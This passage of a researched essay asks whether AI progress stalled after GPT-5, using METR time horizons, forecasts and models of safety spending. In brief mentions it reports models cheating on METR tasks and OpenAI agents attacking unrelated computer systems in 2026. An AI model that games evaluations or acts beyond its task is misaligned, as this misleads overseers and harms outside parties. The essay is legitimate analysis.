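where $p(t)$ is the chance that the model completes a task that takes a person time $t$. $H$ is the time horizon, because the chance is exactly half when $t = H$. The exponent $k$ sets how quickly the model's success falls as tasks get longer.

GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) reports that it completed 25-minute tasks 80% of the time, which implies that $k$ is about 0.8. On that curve, GPT-5 would have roughly a one-in-four chance of completing an eight-hour task. It would be 99% reliable only on tasks that take a person about half a minute, although METR warns that it cannot measure such high reliability accurately. This would help explain how a model that often finished programming tasks that take a person two hours could also fail at simple requests.

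The horizon is measured by how long tasks take people, not how long a model works, and models are usually several times faster. A model does not have an even chance at every task of that length. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. The human times come from people new to the project, as a freelancer might be, so an employee who knows the code would often be faster.

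### Was GPT-5 on trend?

GPT-5 was at least on METR's long-run trend, and probably a little above it. METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, called it "somewhat above-trend" when it came out. The table gives horizons for some notable models. The figures come from different versions of METR's test, so small differences mean little.

| Model | Released | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 9 seconds |
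| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 50 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 1 hour 32 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | 2 hours 42 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |

Horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019. Starting from GPT-4's five minutes, that pace gives the following horizon 29 months later:

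$$5 \times 2^{29/7} \approx 88 \text{ minutes}$$

New Scientist argued that GPT-5 improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Measured by time horizon, the earlier improvement was larger. The horizon grew 33-fold from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and 27-fold from GPT-4 to GPT-5, which reached 137 minutes. But the earlier increase took five months longer, so the horizon doubled slightly faster between GPT-4 and GPT-5 (every 6.1 months) than between GPT-3 and GPT-4 (every 6.7 months).

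One reason not to make too much of this is that the trend had already sped up by 2025, to a doubling every few months. Starting from o3 in April, the older seven-month doubling time predicts about 2 hours 13 minutes by August, almost exactly what GPT-5 achieved. The newer four-month doubling time predicts nearly three hours, so GPT-5 was somewhat behind the faster trend.

The other reason is statistical. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 26 AI systems and found that tasks of 2 minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks of 30 minutes. Outside that range, difficulty rose steadily with each doubling of length. GPT-4's successors therefore gained much of their advantage in a range where longer tasks were barely harder. If doublings within that range are left out, GPT-3 to GPT-4 was worth about 3.7 doublings and GPT-4 to GPT-5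 about 2.2. This rough calculation suggests that New Scientist's claim of a smaller jump was more reasonable than its critics allowed, though it was a mistake to treat a smaller jump as a sign that progress was ending.

The longest horizon then grew much faster. Claude Opus 4.6 reached a horizon of about 12 hours in February 2026, according to a review of METR's method on emptysqua.re. Understanding AI gives GPT-5's horizon as around three hours, not 2 hours 17 minutes. Depending on which figure is right, the longest horizon doubled every two and a half to three months in the half-year after GPT-5. All of that growth was above 30 minutes, where Fithian found no easy stretch.

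A single release can rarely show whether a trend has changed. METR estimated in November 2025 that OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, 18% longer than GPT-5's, but the true figure could have been anywhere from 75 minutes to almost six hours. Someone who checked after only three months might therefore have missed the trend.

### Why the progress was easy to miss

Version names are a poor measure of progress because a company can give any model a new number. People expected GPT-5 to be as far ahead of GPT-4 as GPT-4 had been of GPT-3. Obsolete points out that OpenAI could have given the name GPT-5 to the reasoning model it announced in December 2024, and that the name would probably have seemed more deserved.

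ChatGPT had also given people a misleading idea of normal progress. It launched in late 2022 on technology that was nearly a year old. GPT-4 followed less than four months later, so the public saw a long period of development almost at once. After that, competitors released new models almost as soon as they had trained them, and each one looked like a small step.

GPT-5's time horizon was 27 times as long as GPT-4's, but only 25% longer than that of Grok 4, the previous record holder, which was released a month earlier. Most users in August 2025 were comparing GPT-5 with a model like Grok 4.

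Saturated tests also hide progress. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, GPT-3 scored 44% and GPT-4 scored 86%. No later model could repeat that 42-point jump, because only 14 points were left. Counting mistakes instead can help. On HumanEval, a coding test, GPT-5 scored 26 points higher than GPT-4 and made a fifth as many errors. On SWE-bench Verified, a harder coding test that left more room for improvement, a late-2023 version of GPT-4 solved 2.8% of the problems and GPT-5 solved 65%.

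Some press coverage was misleading. The Financial Times quoted Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, as saying it made sense for people to focus on applications rather than abstract ideas such as AGI. Obsolete reports that the newspaper left out the rest of his remark, that these technologies were "still proceeding very rapidly". The newspaper added more of the quotation after he complained.

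### When passing the test is not enough

METR's own researchers have produced some of the best evidence that test scores exaggerate what AI can do. In August 2025, METR (2025) had Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempt 18 real tasks from two large open-source software projects. Its code passed the projects' tests 38% of the time. The researchers read a sample of 15 submissions, including four that had passed, and judged that none could be used without changes. The code often lacked documentation or adequate tests of its own. They estimated that a person would need about 26 minutes to fix a submission that had passed, about a third of the time the original developers took to complete a task from scratch.

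In a later, larger study, METR (2026) asked four maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a project, to review 296 pieces of AI-written code without telling them who wrote it. As a check, the maintainers also reviewed human code that the projects had already accepted, and approved only 68% of it. After adjusting for that strictness, METR found that the maintainers would reject about half of the AI code that passed the automatic tests.

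Neither study shows that models cannot write usable code. The models got one attempt, while human developers usually receive comments and try again. METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the problems.

Whether the gap is growing matters more than its size when judging a plateau. If tests always exaggerate ability by the same proportion, a rising score still means that ability is rising. The maintainers' approval rate rose about 10 percentage points a year more slowly than the test scores, but the difference largely disappeared when METR compared only the models that had been the best of their time. This is weak evidence that real usefulness was growing more slowly than the scores, and it gives no evidence that the growth had stopped.

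Time horizons also have problems. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis with more realistic uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. This suggests the trend is more reliable than any single horizon. But METR may have had more skilled people attempt the harder tasks, and ErnestScribbler could not test whether that distorts the trend.

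By 2026 METR's test was running out of hard tasks. Its January version was larger than the first, but people had been timed completing only 5 of its 31 long tasks (METR, 2026). In May, when it added Claude Mythos Preview, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. A chart that stopped at 16 hours would show a plateau even if models kept improving.

Cheating can make a time-horizon estimate unreliable. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, the June 2026 estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it left those runs out, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as success. METR did not consider any of the three a robust measurement.

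### How did the fast forecasts do?

Before the first AI winter, optimists' predictions were less accurate than their critics'. In 1958 the AI pioneers Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and prove an important new mathematical theorem. A computer first beat the reigning champion in a match in 1997.

The best-known recent example is *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. In July 2026, with more data, the AI Futures Project raised its estimate of actual progress from about 65% of the scenario's pace to about 75%. The scenario was therefore too fast by about 25 to 35 percentage points, while a forecast of a complete stall would have been too slow by about 65 to 75. Few sceptics predicted a complete stall, however. A forecast of half the scenario's pace would have been more accurate than *AI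 2027* on the earlier estimate and equally accurate on the later one.

Their forecast dates moved later, then earlier. The original scenario had AI coding fully autonomously in 2027. Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reports that the group later moved this to the early 2030s, with superintelligence in 2034. In April 2026, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) moved their forecasts earlier in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*. Daniel Kokotajlo, the scenario's lead author, moved his median date for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028.

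Part of that change came from new measurements, and part was a matter of judgement. Kokotajlo had assumed that a model would need to complete three-year tasks 80% of the time before it could replace a company's programmers. He lowered this to one year because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. If horizons double every four months, as he estimated, lowering the bar that far brings the date forward by

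$$4 \times \log_2 3 \approx 6 \text{ months}$$

In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead acknowledged in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that nobody knew which horizon corresponded to automated coding, or whether any did. They also started using other measures, such as how much AI speeds up engineers.

Forecasters with less interest in AI made the opposite mistake and underestimated its progress. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked tournament participants how likely AI was to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, by 2025. Superforecasters gave it a 2.3% chance and AI experts 8.6%. In July 2025 systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems, which met the gold-medal standard.

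Transformer reported that Greg Burnham of Epoch AI thought those medals should not change people's minds much, because the 2025 problems were fairly easy. He may have been right about the contest, but anyone who concluded from the easy problems that AI mathematics was overrated would have been badly surprised by what followed.

### Where progress stood in December 2026

The mathematical results of autumn 2026 are the clearest evidence against the plateau stories of the year before. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. He had found it with Claude, the company's AI. The next day the Lean community certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). In October OpenAI had posted solutions or progress on 372 other problems, mostly after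 giving an unreleased model one prompt per problem.

*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), an analysis by djbinder on the forum LessWrong, counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as solved within six months, more than mathematicians had solved between 1992 and 2025. It also found no sign that AI succeeded mainly by finding counterexamples, which would have made the results look narrower.

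Measurements of general progress pointed the same way, though people disagreed about the pace. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), the latest update from METR, added much longer and more open-ended tasks to METR's test. Newsroom America reports that some abilities were still growing exponentially. In a separate evaluation, METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 substantially better than the earlier Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers, but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research.

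The strongest evidence of faster progress came from METR's 11-week study of Anthropic's internal data, which included interviews with staff. METR used a capability index, which combines scores from many tests into one number and so is harder to saturate than any single test. According to *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, the index had risen by about 29 points a year since October 2025, up from 15 before, which is 1.9 times as fast (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Under other assumptions about how hard the test questions were, the speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times.

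METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up by October 2026. Outsiders cannot check this guess because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other AI developers. METR also acknowledged that much of the removed evidence had more than one plausible interpretation.

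The AI Futures Project found the assessment convincing enough to move its dates again. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI was speeding up progress at Anthropic to about 1.7 times its past rate, five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Three months earlier, the chance of such a speed-up had been less than 4% under even their most aggressive model. They all now expected an AI that could replace a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slowed down. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano considered an AI takeover possible within 6 to 12 months. It should be fairly clear by the end of 2027 whether these forecasts were right.

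Google DeepMind saw no such acceleration, but it saw no plateau either. In October it reported that its capability index had risen at a steady rate, even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. DeepMind's Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more compute and investment. In late November Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains, which is hard to reconcile with the October report.

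The best remaining case for sceptics comes from tests on ordinary work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI's staff. None of the models, not even the two that topped Epoch AI's capability index, met the standard it expects of an employee.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) makes the same point with data from inside OpenAI and Google. Extending METR's trend suggests that by September the best models could complete tasks that take people almost 27 hours, with 80% reliability. Naam calculates that this is 133 times OpenAI's own figure for real research work, which is about 12 minutes, and 177 times Google's, which is about 9 minutes. Some of the gap may arise because staff give AI tasks that nobody could complete, an objection Naam discusses. But the gap is too large for test results to be a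 guide to what AI does in an office.

Naam argues that real-world progress is much slower than the forecasts and that the gap is widening. But the horizon OpenAI measured on its own work grew between June and October.

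## Is slower progress a good reason to do less about safety now?

Slower progress is a good reason to postpone some safety work, but not to do less of it overall. Research on the flaws of one kind of model can often wait, because researchers will later know more about which systems are dangerous. Training people, passing laws and securing hospitals' computers take years, so that work has to start early even if AGI is fifteen years away. A ceiling on capability would be a better reason to cut back, because it would reduce some dangers rather than just delay them.

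### The case for waiting

People who work on a danger early usually understand it less well than those who work on it later. The philosopher Toby Ord calls this problem nearsightedness in his 2014 essay *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*. Existential risks are dangers that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. Ord imagines someone who spends ten years trying to make self-improving AI safe. She might learn that AI was not the greatest danger, that policy mattered more than research, or that ordinary AI researchers would have solved her problem anyway. Ord thought that specific research done in 2014 could easily be worth less than a tenth as much as the same research done later.

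The history of AI gives some support to doing less about safety now. A researcher who set out in 1980 to make expert systems safe would have little to offer the people who train neural networks today. But in 1972 McCarthy worried that a machine might control the person who presses its reward button. That worry did not depend on any particular kind of program, and it is still useful.

Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, guessed that if AGI did not arrive until 2050, between 1% and 30% of research on the language models of 2022 would still be useful.

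Some people go further and argue that the best time for safety work is just before someone builds the dangerous system. AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* lists this among the objections to slowing AI down. Bostrom (2026) models when to launch superintelligence and reaches a related conclusion that, for many of the values he tried, the best strategy was to move quickly to AGI and then pause briefly before fully deploying it. He warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good. The plan also needs someone able to stop at the last moment, and Trump's answer to Amodei in September 2026 suggests that this would be hard to arrange.

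Work on AI's present harms also competes with work on existential risk for money and attention. In 2025 Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them?* argued that policymakers and researchers with limited resources should spend most of their time on more urgent AI risks. An essay from Harvard's Ash Center points out that many present harms would persist even if the AI bubble deflated, because carbon stays in the air and false information stays online. If AI progress stalled, the case for moving money to reducing these harms would get stronger.

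Brookings does not want people to ignore existential risk. It expects protective measures to become necessary as AI approaches human-level intelligence. Waiting until then works only if people notice in time that AI is getting close and can put the measures in place quickly.

### If AI is a normal technology

The best-known case for expecting slow change is *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight Institute. It compares AI to electricity and the internet, which took decades to transform the world. After a new method appears, someone has to turn it into a product, and organisations have to change how they work before they gain much from it. Factories took nearly 40 years after Edison's first power station to become much more productive, because their owners had to redesign the buildings and the jobs.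 In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for at most 3.5% of working hours.

Narayanan and Kapoor say this argument would hold even if AI methods improved arbitrarily fast, because they think benefits and harms come mainly from using AI, not from developing it. Evidence of a plateau, such as a disappointing model, therefore adds little to their case. David Sacks, by contrast, based his conclusions about the "doomers" on the models' test scores.

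They call catastrophic misalignment by far the most speculative of the AI risks they discuss, meaning that the true risk might be zero and research could find out. For example, in early 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further measurements settled the question. Nuclear war is not speculative in this sense, because more observations are unlikely to reveal whether it will happen. Calling a risk speculative is therefore an argument for more research, and they do ask for more research funding, including for neglected questions such as how criminals actually use AI.

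Their main recommendation is resilience, the ability to limit harm and recover from it. Many of the measures they list would help however AI develops:

- more technical expertise in government and more research on AI risks
- early warning systems and mandatory reports of serious incidents
- protection for whistleblowers and for independent researchers
- support for a free press and other foundations of democracy

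California's SB 53 already includes two of these measures, incident reporting and whistleblower protection, so people with very different expectations about AI can support the same law.

They reject what they call nonproliferation, which includes licences for powerful models and bans on open ones. They argue that such rules would concentrate AI in a few companies and could fail after a single leak. They would cautiously encourage open models instead, while admitting that this could make a superintelligence harder to control. Their main conflict with people who fear a loss of control is therefore over rules for open models, though the two sides could agree on most of a research budget.

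Their reassurance about misalignment is less convincing than their account of slow adoption. They argue that a system which took orders too literally, or lacked common sense, would fail in minor jobs long before anyone trusted it with important ones. But the OpenAI agents that attacked unrelated computer systems in 2026 did so before anyone had trusted them with important decisions. The damage was small and people noticed, which fits the essay's description of deception as an engineering problem, but it would be unwise to assume that people will notice every time.

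In May 2026, after Mythos had shown how well AI could hack, the two returned to the subject in the Knight Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, a reply to the writer Derek Thompson, who accepted their view on jobs but not on safety. They said they had never relied on slow adoption in their argument about misuse, because a criminal can use AI immediately even though a company may need years to reorganise around it.

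They estimated that the best models' abilities become widely available within a few months. If restrictions delay access only that long, governments need to use the time to protect schools, hospitals and power grids. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that the US government is bad at this kind of work, which needs new laws, money and cooperation between agencies. They warn that if the government does not invest heavily in resilience, it will resort to more drastic, less effective measures.

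Even the best-known advocates of the view that AI will change things slowly do not recommend waiting. A review in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, adds that their argument does not extend to laws on present harms such as deepfakes. Someone who cites "AI as normal technology" as a reason to postpone safety spending is relying on its forecast while ignoring its policy recommendations.

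### Doubting the hype and wanting more safety work

Gary Marcus has been among the loudest critics of forecasts that AGI is near, but he wants society to put far more effort into making AI safe. In his 2026 newsletter post *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, he argues that even a decade or two would leave little time to prepare.

Marcus thinks people who tried to slow AI down by announcing that AGI was imminent defeated their own purpose, because their warnings gave AI companies free publicity and convinced the White House that the technology was vital to the nation. He thinks this helps explain why Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth pushed so hard when Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for mass surveillance or for drones without human control. He also fears that people who have heard false alarms will ignore a real one.

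It is hard to tell how much the warnings contributed, because AI companies were telling investors and officials about their products' power anyway, and Hegseth could see some military uses for himself. Some of Marcus's views on the technology are also hard to defend after the mathematical results of autumn 2026. In a draft from the summer of 2025, he saw no evidence that AI could outcompete human scientists at anything but menial work. This doesn't weaken his case for safety work, which assumed that AGI was far away and would be stronger if AGI were closer.

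In a Vox newsletter from August 2024, before either slowdown story, the journalist Kelsey Piper worried about a similar loss of credibility (Piper, 2024). She wrote that many people had come to see AI safety as the claim that superintelligence would arrive within a few years. If it didn't arrive by then, she expected to hear that "it turns out we didn't need AI safety".

Piper thought it would be a mistake to respond to slower progress by doing less about safety, because the basic argument for concern does not depend on when powerful AI arrives. AI that reasons as well as people, and much faster, seems possible. It would be worth a lot of money, so companies will keep trying to build it, and nobody knows how to supervise such a system if it acts independently. A failed product or a falling share price does not refute any of these claims. Investors need to know whether the next model will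 be six months late, but she advised policymakers not to get too involved in such questions. If a company promises a dangerously powerful system and fails to build it, policymakers should be glad of the extra time to work out the best policy.

After the reports of November 2024, Piper joked that many sceptics had "predicted 20 of the last two AI slowdowns". She wrote that AI would change the world even if nobody ever trained a larger model, and argued in *Is AI progress slowing down?* that businesses had not yet found many of the valuable uses for existing models.

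Piper is right that booms and busts are a poor guide to whether AI could become dangerous. But a severe bust could leave fewer people trying to build powerful AI, and a true ceiling on AI progress would undermine her premise that powerful AI is possible. Her argument also shows only that safety matters at some point, so someone could accept all of it and still prefer to start safety work in 2035.

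### An eight-year programme

Whether to start now depends heavily on lead time, the time a safety measure takes to become effective after work on it starts. Suppose that a programme takes $L$ years and begins $s$ years from now, and that AGI is equally likely to arrive at any moment between year $a$ and year $b$. The probability that the programme finishes first is

$$P = \frac{b - (s + L)}{b - a}$$

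as long as it finishes between those two years. If it finishes before year $a$, the probability is 1, and if it finishes after year $b$, it is 0.

Training a generation of safety inspectors might take eight years. If AGI is equally likely to arrive at any time between years 4 and 14, a programme that starts now has a probability of $(14 - 8)/10 = 0.6$ of finishing before AGI arrives. The table compares this with waiting five years to start, and with AGI arriving five years later.

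| | AGI in years 4 to 14 | AGI in years 9 to 19 |
|---|---|---|
| Start now | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Start in 5 years | 0.1 | 0.6 |

Slower progress raises the chance of finishing in time from 60% to 100%, but only if the programme starts within a year. Each further year of delay lowers the chance by 10 percentage points, so if its sponsors respond to slower progress by waiting five years, the chance falls back to 60%.

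Slower progress can also be a reason to do more about safety now, because it makes some longer programmes worthwhile. If AGI will arrive by year 14, a 15-year programme can't finish in time, so nobody would start it. If AGI is equally likely to arrive at any time between years 9 and 19, the programme has a 40% chance of finishing first.

So far the example ignores nearsightedness. Suppose that a programme started now has only a probability $q$ of suiting the AI that eventually arrives, while one started in five years is certain to suit it. In the faster world, starting now is better if

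$$0.6\,q > 0.1$$

which means that $q$ must be above about 17%. In the slower world, starting now is better only if $q$ is above 60%. So slower progress does strengthen the case for waiting, but only for work that might easily miss its target. Research that depends on the details of one type of model may well fall below 60%. Repairing the software in a hospital is much safer, because the repair is useful whatever kind of AI the attacker has.

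In real programmes, staff can change direction after three years, and half-trained inspectors are better than none. Both facts favour starting early, because they make it less of a gamble than the example suggests.

### How the arrival date changes the best budget

Cook and Corlouer built a more detailed model to find out how fast donors should spend. They treat all donors as one funder with about $4 billion for AI safety. Each year the funder can pay for research or for influence over AI developers. Unspent money grows by 20% a year at first and eventually by 8.5%. Influence loses half its value in about three years unless the funder renews it. The chance that AGI goes well rises with preparation along an S-shaped curve, so extra preparation achieves little at first, then a lot, then little again.

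The table shows what share of its money the funder should spend each year up to 2030, depending on how hard it is to make AGI safe. A range means Cook and Corlouer give more than one figure.

| Even chance of AGI by | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 25% | 30% | 35% |
| 2040 | 18% | 12% | 6–8% |
| 2050 | 15% | 10% | 5–9% |

If AGI arrives later, it is better to spend more slowly, and much better if safety is hard. But donors were spending at most 3% of their capital a year when Cook and Corlouer wrote, so even the slowest schedule would have meant spending more.

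A better argument for waiting is that a funder who gets the timing wrong may lose very little. If safety is hard and AGI is likely only by 2050, the best spending schedule improves the outcome by less than 2% compared with spending a steady 4% a year. If safety is moderately hard and AGI is likely by 2030, the improvement is 39%.

The exact percentages deserve little trust. The model has about 40 inputs, and Cook says he spent at least five minutes on each of his guesses, "sometimes no more". The model assumes that research loses 3% of its value a year, which would leave about 43% of it useful after 28 years. That is more than the 1% to 30% he guessed for research on language models, so the model probably overstates the value of early research. It also handles work by outsiders, such as university researchers, badly. Cook and Corlouer consider this its biggest weakness, especially if AGI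 is far off.

*The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* and *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* both present models in which an earlier date for AGI calls for faster spending, but at the extreme they differ sevenfold on how fast. The second model never recommends spending more than 5% a year, even if AGI is likely to come early. Its author answers the question of whether short timelines mean faster spending: "Yes. Maybe. If this model is correct. Which it's not." In the first model, spending peaks after the single most likely year for AGI, a result that one reader of the forum version found so odd that it might count against the whole model.

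Another problem with Cook and Corlouer's model is that it assumes unspent money grows steadily, when a donor who waits also risks having nothing left to give. Their estimate of donors' wealth, published on 24 October 2022, included $17 billion belonging to Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of FTX. FTX filed for bankruptcy 18 days later.

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones examines how much society should spend, not when. In his model, people divide their income between ordinary consumption and reducing a single risk that AI kills everyone at the end of a fixed period. He starts with a 1% risk in ten years, half of which no amount of money can remove. Spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of the rest. He values a life at $10 million, roughly as US agencies do, and gives no weight to future generations. On these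 assumptions, the best choice is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year.

Even 1% of American GDP would be nearly $300 billion, more than 150 times what the main charitable funders expect to give to AI safety in 2026. The next table shows how the answer changes with the date. The third column multiplies the annual share by the number of years.

| Years until the risk | Best spending per year | Total spending, in years of GDP | Risk that remains |
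|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 16.9% of GDP | 0.8 | 0.78% |
| 10 | 15.8% of GDP | 1.6 | 0.67% |
| 20 | 10.2% of GDP | 2.0 | 0.62% |

When the danger moves from 10 years away to 20, the best annual safety budget falls by about a third, but total spending rises. People spread the work over more years and end up safer.

Jones also works out when it is best to spend nothing. This happens roughly when

$$\xi \times T \times W < 1$$

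where $\xi$ is the share of the removable risk that a year's GDP would eliminate, $T$ is the number of years until the risk, and $W$ is what people would pay to remove all the removable risk, in years of GDP. His starting values give $0.5 \times 10 \times 0.6 = 3$, well above the threshold. At 20 years, $W$ falls to about 0.37 because people have less life left to lose, but $T$ doubles, so the result is about 3.7. A later date therefore does not bring the best budget any closer to zero. A smaller danger does. If the risk is 0.1% instead of 1%, the result is 0.3, and the best budget is nothing.

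In this model, slower progress changes $T$, which lowers the annual budget somewhat. A ceiling on AI capabilities could shrink the risk itself, perhaps enough to make spending to reduce it a waste.

Narayanan and Kapoor would object to this kind of calculation. They argue that nobody has a sound basis for estimating the probability of an AI catastrophe, and that such estimates often differ by orders of magnitude. In Jones's model, a tenfold change in one guess moves the best budget from 15.8% of GDP to zero. When he ran it 10 million times with uncertain inputs, the best budget averaged 8.1% of GDP but was zero in a third of the runs. These results vary too much to set a budget by. But if nobody can tell a 1% risk from a 0.1% risk, finding out which is right would be extremely valuable, and Narayanan and Kapoor also want to fund that research.

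Jones's model leaves out lead time. It assumes that a dollar spent in the first year has the same effect as one spent in the last, so a government cannot use it to decide whether to start spending this year or next.

### What can wait?

Ord's 2014 essay gives four reasons to do some work early, even though it is hard to see far ahead. A movement heading in the wrong direction loses less if it changes course soon. Skills and well-run organisations are useful for longer if people build them early. Recruitment compounds, so an hour spent on it at the start might produce a hundred hours of work later. Some research has to happen in a fixed order, so adding people at the end does not help. Ord was least sure about this last reason, since the business examples he knew involved delays of only a couple of years.

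Nearsightedness is also less of a problem for money, trained people and political influence, because they can be redirected when the danger becomes clearer. He therefore recommended about a decade of building up such resources, followed by more research on specific risks. He based this on a survey in which the median expert gave a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI by 2040. By his timetable, that decade ended in 2024. A long delay in AI progress would push the timetable back, but more than a thousand people now work on AI safety. Having them stop until the danger looks closer would probably waste much of what was built up over that decade.

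The table applies the same reasoning to several kinds of work.

| Kind of work | Can it wait if progress slows? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Safety tests for one particular model | Mostly | Quick to make and soon out of date |
| Detailed plans that rely on existing safety techniques | Mostly | Most useful if AGI comes soon |
| Basic research with many steps | Partly | The first steps hold up the rest |
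| Training researchers and founding organisations | No | Slow to pay off, easy to redirect |
| Incident reporting and whistleblower laws | No | Slow to pass, useful in any case |
| Securing hospitals, power grids and DNA suppliers | No | Criminals can use existing models |

The best time to spend money on influence over AI companies is less clear. Influence fades quickly, because the company that matters today may not matter in ten years, and that is a reason to wait. But it also gets more expensive as more people compete for it, which is a reason to spend sooner. Cook guessed that by 2022 a dollar bought only 60% as much influence as in 2015, and that it would eventually buy only 2% as much.

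The sensible response to slower progress can also differ from person to person. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough research note, suggests that experienced researchers who can start at once may achieve most if AI research becomes fully automated by about 2027. Donors may achieve more if it happens around 2035, because new organisations need time before they can use large sums well. Teaching school pupils about AI safety is much less useful if AGI is one year away than if it is ten years away. But Forethought warns that some of the work for a distant AGI has to begin now.

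Nobody knows which of these futures to plan for. In *Broad Timelines*, a March 2026 Forethought essay, Ord gives a 50% chance of transformative AI by 2038 and an 80% chance that it arrives in 3 to 100 years. Other forecasters have since moved to much earlier dates. Ord compares an official who picks the slowest credible forecast to a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't. The uncertainty is unlikely to be resolved before powerful AI arrives, and by then only crude and hasty measures will be left.

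He recommends that governments lean towards preparing for an early arrival, when the world would be least ready, without giving up slow projects. One of his examples is a book, which takes about five years to have much effect. For a while he thought AGI was too close for him to write another one, but he puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at only about one in five, so a book started now would probably come out in time.

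## How far should reports of a plateau change precautionary policy?

A report of a plateau should, alone, change precautionary policy very little. Such reports appear often whether or not AI has stalled, so they are weak evidence, which should reverse a decision only if it was already close. Measurements of capability deserve more weight, and a run of poor results would be a good reason to drop some precautions. Governments can also choose policies that make sense at any pace of progress, such as permanent testing teams and rules that take effect only when a model shows a dangerous ability. The most serious weakness of these policies is that such rules may take effect too late.

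### From a headline to a probability

Suppose an official thinks there is a 15% chance that AI has reached a lasting plateau, and then reads in a newspaper that progress has stalled. If AI has plateaued, a story like this might appear with probability 0.9. If AI is still improving, one could still appear after a disappointing launch, say with probability 0.5. The likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the story is if AI has plateaued than if it hasn't, is then 0.9/0.5, or 1.8.

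To update, the official multiplies the odds of a plateau by this ratio:

$$\frac{0.15}{0.85} \times \frac{0.9}{0.5} \approx 0.32$$

Odds of 0.32 to 1 correspond to a probability of 0.32/1.32, or about 24%. So the story raises the chance of a plateau from 15% to 24% and lowers the chance of continued progress from 85% to 76%.

Testers then measure a new model and find it is on the long-run trend. Suppose this result is four times as likely without a plateau as with one. The official divides the odds of a plateau by four and gets 0.08, a probability of about 7%. After both pieces of evidence, the official should think a plateau is less likely than before reading the newspaper.

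These inputs are illustrative, and the answer depends heavily on how likely plateau stories are to appear while AI is still improving. If that chance were 10%, the same headline would raise the probability of a plateau to 61%. If it were 80%, which may be closer to the truth given how many such claims have failed since 2022, the probability would rise only to 17%.

The evidence may also not be independent. The slowdown articles in New Scientist, the New Yorker and the Financial Times were all responses to GPT-5's launch. Someone who counted them separately would multiply the odds by 1.8 three times and reach 51%, when the right answer was probably still close to 24%.

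Reassuring evidence can have the same problem. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study for the think tank RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) warn that forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives, so they may make the same mistakes. Tests can also miss a recent plateau, because if AI stopped improving last month, a model that finished training before then could still be on trend. If an on-trend result is only 1.5 times as likely without a plateau as with one, it lowers the probability of a plateau from 24% to 17%, nearly cancelling the effect of the story.

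Measurements can also support a plateau. If a below-trend result is four times as likely with a plateau as without one, it would raise the official's estimate of the probability of a plateau from 24% to 56%. That would be a much better reason than any headline to reconsider policies that assume rapid progress.

### When a new probability changes a decision

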